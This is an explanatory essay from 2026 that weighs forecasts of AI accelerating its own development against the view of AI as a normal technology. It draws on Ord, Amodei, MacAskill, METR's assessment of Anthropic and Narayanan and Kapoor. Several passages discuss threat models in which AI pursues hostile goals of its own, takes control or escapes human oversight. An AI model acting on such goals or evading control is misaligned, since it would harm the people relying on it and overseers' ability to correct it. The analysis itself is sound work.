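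Even so, extinction is a serious problem for people alive today. A one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, which is ample reason for governments to spend money on prevention. Thorstad agrees that some precautions may be worth paying for even if only the present generation is counted. He argues only against the further claim that preventing extinction outweighs almost everything else.

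### Reasons to expect the danger to fall

Those who believe that risk is high now usually argue that technology has become powerful. Future technology will presumably be even more powerful, so something else has to bring the risk down.

Sagan and Ord hope humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may learn prudence, patience and unity, and points out that a group can acquire virtues its individual members lack. Thorstad replies that neither writer explains how this would reduce the risk by a large factor. He considers a country with 5 percent of the world's population, slightly more than the United States has. If it merged into a single world state, he reasons, its concern would extend to twenty times as many people, so it should care at most twenty times as much about the risk.

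This last argument underestimates what cooperation can do. The Soviet Union and the United States rejected each other's terms in 1946 because each feared that the other would cheat, not because they cared about too few people. A single authority would have removed that fear. But governments' record so far gives Ord only modest support. The Montreal Protocol greatly reduced one danger within a few decades without any obvious improvement in human character. Nuclear stockpiles have also fallen by more than four-fifths from their peak, but the last treaty limiting the two largest has expired. Ord's argument requires a permanent fall in risk across every dangerous technology.

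Wealth might also reduce the danger. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk rises with the amount people consume and falls with the amount they spend on safety. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so it makes sense to shift workers and research towards safety, though risk may rise for a long time before it falls. In the simplest case, if consumption grows tenfold and safety output grows a hundredfold, risk falls by a factor of ten.

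Thorstad considers this among the best arguments that the danger is temporary, but he doubts that consumption is the main cause of the risks that worry Ord. Engineered diseases depend on what people know how to make. Research on safety can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way. But each country would rather let others pay for the world's safety, and politicians who face an election soon have little reason to spend on distant generations.

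Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which make up very little of the total risk Ord estimates. It would offer much less protection from an engineered disease that travellers could carry, or from a hostile superintelligence able to build spacecraft. Colonies several light years away might be safer, but humanity will not have them for a very long time.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. This is a large omission, because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate and some of the danger may come only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, argues that a superintelligence might kill everyone when it first appears, but that if it did not, the risk might not persist. A model with the same risk in every century does not fit this kind of one-time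 danger, known as a step hazard. The reply also puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent.

A chance of that size would greatly increase the value of reducing risk. Suppose there is a 5 percent probability that the risk stays high for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent a century, and a 95 percent probability that it stays at 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 8v, roughly eighty times as much as under constant risk. If the probability of the fall is only half a percent, the same cut is worth 0.9v. The astronomical stakes therefore depend heavily on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure, and the reply's author acknowledged in the comments that 5 percent was a subjective judgement.

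The main objection to Bostrom's remedy, a world government, also applies to an AI system able to suppress every dangerous technology. Such a system would have to monitor and overrule people in much the same way. If its designers gave it the wrong aims, or used it to impose their own, later generations might have no way to correct this.

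## The argument that AI will compress decades of change into years

Bostrom's urn leaves open how fast people draw from it. Some writers now expect AI to speed up the drawing so much that governments could not deal with one discovery before the next arrived. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI will soon match or surpass the best human experts at research.
2. Its owners will be able to run millions of copies cheaply, each working many times faster than a person.
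3. These copies will do much of the work of developing better AI, so AI will improve faster and faster.
4. So much extra research will produce about a century of technological progress in a decade or less.
5. Laws, treaties and human deliberation will not speed up nearly as much, so many disruptive changes will arrive in the time institutions normally need to respond to one.

Most recent measurements concern what AI can do and whether it speeds up its own development. There is much less evidence about how fast other technologies would then advance.

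### A country of geniuses

The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, and work alone for days or weeks, asking questions when necessary. It would have no body but could direct robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

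He then asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared around 2027, able to take ten actions for every one by other countries. He lists five risks. The geniuses might have hostile goals of their own. If they obeyed people, terrorists might use them to cause destruction, or a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country of geniuses might put masses of people out of work or concentrate wealth in very few hands. Finally, so much new technology might destabilise societies indirectly.

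In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI could be one or two years away, though possibly much further. AI systems had improved steadily for about a decade as companies trained them with more computing power. AI was also writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought it might build its next generation without human help within one or two years. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work.

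Amodei admits that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects, and he rejects the view that disaster is inevitable. But he heads Anthropic, which sells the technology, and forecasting enormous power can attract investors as well as alarm regulators. In November 2026 the company was preparing what could be the largest stock market flotation ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He also sees unreleased models months before the public does, so his forecast is worth checking against outside evidence.

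### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a hundred years of technological development in less than ten. MacAskill takes the prospect of such abrupt change seriously even though he argued in 2020 that people alive today are probably not the most influential in history.

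Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total intellectual work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast, which implies growth of about 25-fold a year. If AI now did 1 percent as much research as people do, at that rate it would do a quarter as much after one year and about six times as much after two.

The computing power that companies use in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training add another factor of three. Together, these gains are roughly equivalent to multiplying computing power by more than 30 each year. The figures are rough, and for 2022 to 2024 the 90 percent interval for growth in training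 computing ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. The timing of the predicted compression also depends on how much useful research AI does now, which growth rates do not measure.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, its decision would have been quite different and much riskier.

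Decades of change compressed into years would be hard to manage because people would still think, negotiate and learn at their old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a small example of a fixed institutional schedule, they note that a US Food and Drug Administration committee met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after its maker announced trial results, possibly because the agency had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

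Their list of challenges is longer than Amodei's. It includes takeover by AI or by whoever controls it, new weapons of mass destruction, and the possibility that someone might permanently entrench one set of values. Governments would have to decide what rights digital minds should have and who may claim resources in space, while AI might make it harder for people to tell what is true. Advanced AI could help solve some of these problems, but others would arise before it was available. For example, an agreement to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will end up with it.

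### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has the most widely used measure of progress towards expert-level work. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to an AI model, and estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary tests soon become too easy to show improvement. Measuring difficulty in human time lets METR compare models from different years on one scale.

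| Model | Released or tested | Time horizon at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Featured Research* found broadly similar rates on nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, computer use and self-driving. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months. In March, METR corrected its method, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. In May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

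A model with a time horizon of 12 hours fails half the tasks that take a person 12 hours, so it cannot replace a person for that long, and most employers would want it to be more reliable. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6, its horizon was 14.5 hours at 50 percent success but only about an hour at 80 percent. The tasks also have clear goals and checkable answers, so they barely test the ability to choose a question and recognise when a result is worth pursuing, which is much of a scientist's skill. The trend is strong evidence that AI can do longer pieces of technical work, but much weaker evidence that it will soon equal the best researchers.

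### Early evidence on AI-assisted research

The argument depends partly on whether AI speeds up the people who develop it. METR's first careful test suggested the opposite. In early 2025, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24 percent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

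That result is now out of date. In METR's February 2026 update, researchers thought developers were probably faster with newer tools, but could not say by how much. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so those who benefited most were probably missing from the data. METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. These estimates may be unreliable, since the earlier trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

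Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used standard economic models to calculate that this implied each researcher's output had at least doubled. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. One reader commented on Kwa's note that his team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. If the same is true of research, much of the additional code adds little.

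### Inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually see only the models that companies release. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the improvement came from AI. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, staff surveys and internal documents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR does not accept payment for such assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

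METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, reports that most of the team believed Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one year.

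METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably been important in late 2025. If the 80 percent refers to the additional speed, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

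People were still doing the most important work. METR found that staff used AI mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions in a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He summarized METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Employees rated AI as much more useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

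The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, which may be the easiest for AI companies to improve on. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later improvement look like a larger acceleration. However, METR thought the index had sometimes understated growth in models' practical effects.

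The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. Among released models, Claude Opus 4.7 was close to Anthropic's earlier trend, while Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old rate. An earlier Anthropic estimate of the acceleration, made before METR added newer internal models, was 1.7.

Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement about a company that chose what the public would see. METR did publish findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including a companion review that said the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic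 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Their surprise makes wishful thinking by METR a less likely explanation for the result, though it does not correct errors in Anthropic's index.

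### Whether the acceleration would compound

The threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it might be about to meet this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says she thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

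The argument depends on whether each new generation of AI speeds up research by as much as the last. If each generation doubles the speed at which researchers can build the next, and the first takes six months, the others would take three months, six weeks and so on, and an unlimited number would fit into a single year. No real process could continue this way. If instead the first new generation makes research 100 percent faster, the next 50 percent, then 25 percent and so on, research would speed up for a while but never reach five times its original pace. Both patterns include a doubling, so measuring a single doubling can't show which one research is following.

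The gains from adding AI researchers might shrink because research also needs computing power and data. An AI company has to test ideas by training models, and a million copies of an AI scientist would compete for the same chips. The copies would also tend to share blind spots, so they would be less useful than a million independent experts. Epoch AI, a research institute, suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, or from a few methods that work best at large scale. If so, more researchers without more computing power and data would achieve much less than one would expect from past efficiency gains.

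Some of the recent acceleration may also have a less dramatic explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch AI attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new method can speed up improvement for a time even if AI did none of the research, and it need not lead to another such method.

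METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would stop progress over the following 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic removed some of the evidence, including the analysis outsiders would need to judge the conclusion for themselves. The feedback loop has probably begun, since AI now helps to make better AI, but it is unknown how strong the loop will be after another year.

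### From faster AI to faster technology

Even a strong feedback loop inside AI companies would not by itself produce a century of progress in a decade. METR measured a doubling at one company, on tasks that computers can mostly score, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim requires a tenfold acceleration across technology as a whole.

Slow steps limit that acceleration. If a fifth of a research project's time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, the project could go at most five times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. For a tenfold speed-up, those experiments could take no more than a tenth of the original time. The same arithmetic could reconcile the twelvefold estimates of Anthropic's staff with METR's twofold one. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast.

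Researchers running a drug trial have to wait to see whether patients get better, and a particle accelerator takes years to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and expect much faster progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in drug development or high-energy physics. Researchers can sometimes avoid a slow step, for example by simulating an experiment or running many at once, which makes the limit less rigid. Still, rapid progress in a few fields looks much more likely than a century of progress in every field at once. Those few fields could include dangerous ones such as computer hacking, which doesn't require a laboratory.

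AI researchers are divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them what would happen once machines could outperform people at every task. The median respondent put the chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point at 20 percent, and within thirty years at 80 percent. The median respondent also gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct, the middle option. The answers had hardly changed since 2016, before most of the progress described here, so they may reflect general attitudes more than evidence.

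### Many changes in one response time

Binding American guidelines on recombinant DNA came just under 23 months after biologists' public warning, one of the fastest responses in the earlier cases. Over 23 months, AI's time horizon would grow about tenfold if it doubled every seven months, and about 54-fold if it doubled every four. If experts gave a similar warning about AI when models could complete 16-hour tasks, models 23 months later could complete tasks of about four working weeks at the slower rate and about five months at the faster one. This calculation assumes that the trend continues well beyond the range METR can measure.

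Overlapping problems would strain institutions even more than speed alone. If a century normally brought ten technologies as troublesome as CFCs, and each needed the 17 years it took to agree an effective response to ozone loss, governments would be working on only one or two at a time. If all ten arrived within a decade, the same legislators, diplomats and scientific advisers would still be working on every one when the decade ended.

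But institutions can sometimes act faster than usual. Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take effect quickly because governments agreed the procedure in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to help officials analyse problems and negotiate, though people would still have to decide whom and what to trust. Companies, hospitals and armies also have to adopt inventions before they cause disruption. If adoption is slow, a century of discoveries made in ten years could take far longer than a decade to change how people live.

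## The argument that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that slow adoption will delay most of AI's effects, however fast the technology improves. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

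A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still be important. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, put it on the scale of the industrial revolution. He and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, which they find in both hopeful and fearful forecasts. The word "normal" has still caused problems. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the ideal title would have been simply "AI as Technology". Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objected to calling AI normal at all.

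Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as an account of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation. Combining the three makes the thesis hard to test, because if people handed control to AI systems, the prediction would fail but the recommendation could still have been right.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that several stages separate a better AI model from a change in the economy, and that something different slows each stage. Commentators often treat a better model as if it had already changed the economy. The law review site Jotwell illustrates the stages with legal work, and the table extends its example.

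| Stage | What happens | In legal work | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods or build more capable models | A better language model | Costly experiments, and a habit of crowding into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn models into products | A tool for legal research | Making the product reliable enough to sell |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the product | Lawyers try the tool and learn its faults | Training, habit and distrust |
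| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change around it | Firms change how they staff and bill for cases | Regulation, and the need for many people to change together |

Self-driving cars show how long the innovation stage can last. Prototypes drove themselves on test routes in the 2000s. More computing power would not have removed the delay that followed, because engineers could learn about rare dangers only by driving on real roads, and they could not safely move to busier roads until the cars had coped with quiet ones.

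Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Prospect magazine highlights the essay's example of a program that warned American hospitals of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new products slowly.

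On this account, neither a sudden leap in what models can do nor a disappointing release should change anyone's view of how fast society will change. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when readers moved towards their position after OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of expectations in August 2025, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. How people use existing models is a better test of their view.

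### How factories took to electricity

People who argue that AI is a normal technology use the electrification of American factories as their main precedent. Thomas Edison opened New York's first central power station in 1882. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau's summary of research by the economic historian Paul David, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Motors took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to supply half. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, says factories took nearly half a century after the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s to make full use of electricity.

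Electric motors worked well, but existing factories did not suit them. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short and placed machines according to how much power they needed. Many first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved little. They gained more by giving each machine its own small motor, because they could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this meant abandoning usable buildings and retraining managers and workers. Productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than before.

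The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), lists the inventions of the past 150 years, from electric light to the internet. Several of them automated parts of research, as AI is now doing, yet economic growth did not speed up. American income per person grew at about 2 percent a year throughout.

The precedent of electrification probably overstates how long AI will take. People can use a chatbot without rewiring a building, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once. They think this makes AI seem to spread faster than it does, because people must decide immediately whether to use each new feature, whereas computers were once too expensive for many people to have a choice. But AI can also help a firm plan its own reorganisation,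 which an electric motor could not do. Their argument would still hold if the delay were shorter than forty years, but not if it were only two or three.

### What the adoption figures show

People who think AI is spreading at unprecedented speed usually point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the popular chart of this growth compares ChatGPT with services that had reasons to start slowly. A social network is of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. But growth later sped up again, and by OpenAI's count, weekly users doubled from 400 million in February 2025 to 800 million in October.

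People who adopt a product may still use it very little. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on a given day. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, reported that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Those figures predate the AI agents of 2026.

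Newer surveys by the US Census Bureau regularly ask a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI in less than five years. That would be far quicker than electrification, but the two measures differ. The surveys count a firm that uses AI only to draft letters, while David measured the power that drove the machines.

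*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of managers by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This may be because firms have adopted AI but not yet reorganized their work around it, because competition has forced them to pass the savings on to customers, or because the agents are not much use. The survey results are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

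Software is the best place to look for early effects because programmers adopted AI sooner than almost anyone else. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared how much code people produced with how much software they released and how often others downloaded it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

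In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan explained this kind of gap by dividing a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Each takes roughly a third of the time, and AI has mainly sped up the writing. If writing code became 2.8 times as fast, to match the rise of 180 percent, the whole job would take 2/3 + (1/3)/2.8, or about 79 percent, of the original time, and output would rise by 27 percent. That is close to the 30 percent the economists measured. The match may be partly luck, because an increase in code doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in coding speed.

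Unreliable agents are another reason for the gap. An agent that scores 70 percent on a test might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, so a firm can safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30 percent of the time on every task, so somebody has to check all its work. Ordinary benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured consistency separately, along with whether agents handled small changes, detected their own failures, and made errors that people could fix. Over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

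The figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's economic effects so far. Many people use AI, most use it lightly, and few firms can show a profit from it. But the figures all lag behind the models, and none measures what happens inside the companies that build AI.

### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI systems eventually taking control, even if they are adopted slowly, confuse intelligence with power. They define intelligence as the ability to do well at tasks and power as the ability to change the world. However intelligent a system is, it needs money, access and authority to have power, and people can withhold all three.

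"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is unlikely to leave people far behind in most tasks. Human brains have hardly changed since ancient times, but modern people would seem superintelligent to an ancient visitor because they have better tools and more knowledge. On this view, AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. Some tasks also have limits that neither people nor AI can pass. For example, chaos theory rules out predicting the exact weather a year ahead.

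Their essay made the testable predictions that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests, but it is close enough to be evidence against the prediction.

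Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI does more of the thinking, more of people's work will be controlling it. Factory workers similarly went from supplying much of the muscle to running the machines that replaced it, and Narayanan compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator. People would specify tasks, limit what a system may access, monitor it, check its work and stop it when something goes wrong. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and does not depend on giving AI the right goals.

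Keeping people in control costs money, and a firm that checks every decision will be slower than a rival that does not. Mounk suggested to Narayanan that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and need far less human judgement. In his keynote, Narayanan said that a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, whatever the AI's goals. He wants policy and politics to prevent it. Human control would then depend less on slow diffusion than on institutions' willingness to forbid some profitable uses.

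### AI as a social technology

Some social scientists see even more continuity with the past. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, building on earlier work by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, James Evans and their colleagues, treats AI models as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy are older examples. No individual can understand a society of millions, so each of these reduces it to a summary that people can act on. A price sums up many facts about supply and demand, and a census sorts households into categories. A language model summarises the patterns in an enormous body of text, so its users deal indirectly with the people who wrote that text.

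AI models, like other summaries, leave things out. A model trained to do well on average does worse in rare situations, and its output may not show when this happens. An office that used one to decide on benefits might therefore fail people with unusual lives, as rigid bureaucracies have always done. On this view, a "singularity" of sudden and total change began two centuries ago with the industrial revolution, and AI is a further stage of it. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems.

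Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies complicates the image of a race between technology and institutions. When a government office starts to rely on AI, the technology changes how the office gets information and makes decisions, so the office is not simply falling behind or catching up. The comparison is not especially reassuring, since markets and bureaucracies have often done serious harm to people who had no say in them. It also fits a chatbot that answers questions better than an agent that takes hundreds of actions on its own, because such an agent could break into a computer, which a price or a census cannot do.

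### Progress inside the companies

AI companies can use their own models without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, depends on this. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that the scenario has a company develop superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated trial in the outside world. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that AI would expand each leading company's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

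Most of the limits on how fast AI is adopted are weak at AI companies, where the work is already on computers, the staff are eager users, and no regulator has to approve a new tool. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from writing all its own code to delegating much of it to agents. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, though people still chose which problems to work on.

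Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position on recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to achieving it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway because the obstacles are outside the lab. They conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026, four months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Narayanan was telling researchers to take self-improvement seriously. He now called the framework correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern, which is a narrower and more defensible claim than the original.

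He still denied that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from software that tunes its own settings, which has existed for years, to a system that replaces all the world's AI researchers. Even the more ambitious kind would not by itself produce AI that thinks like a person, does most paid work or cures cancer. New treatments often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. He also thinks self-improvement will be easiest where a computer can check the answer, as with speed and efficiency, and hardest where the work needs creativity.

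His group has started to test this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 report, describes a test in which agents worked on questions from two unpublished papers and the people who wrote those papers judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the judges rejected both pieces of work. The test covered only two cases, and more capable models came out within weeks.

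The reply works well for jobs and medicine, where much of the delay happens outside the computer. It is a weaker answer to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique which argues that change can be gradual and still be unlike anything earlier technologies brought. The reply is weakest for abilities such as finding flaws in software, which can be used without clinical trials or customers willing to adopt them.

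### Harm that does not wait for adoption

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) that AI's effects on jobs looked normal so far, but he didn't think its risks were normal. He feared cyberattacks, biological weapons and abilities that surprise even the developers, and thought these might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous models.

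Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accepted that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks. They call this ability to withstand attacks resilience, and they prefer building it to nonproliferation, which means keeping most people from getting dangerous capabilities.

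"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI has no chokepoint like the scarce materials that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Its basic methods are public, and rivals and freely downloadable models catch up with the leaders within months. To enforce a ban on its spread, governments would have to license each release and restrict open models, and they would face the same demand with every later technology. If the ban were the main defence, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

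Resilience means placing defences at many points. To make a biological weapon, an attacker has to obtain materials, use special equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from a text. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not AI gave the advice. In computer security, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. They acknowledge that such transitions can be rough, as when teenagers brought down major websites in the early years of the internet.

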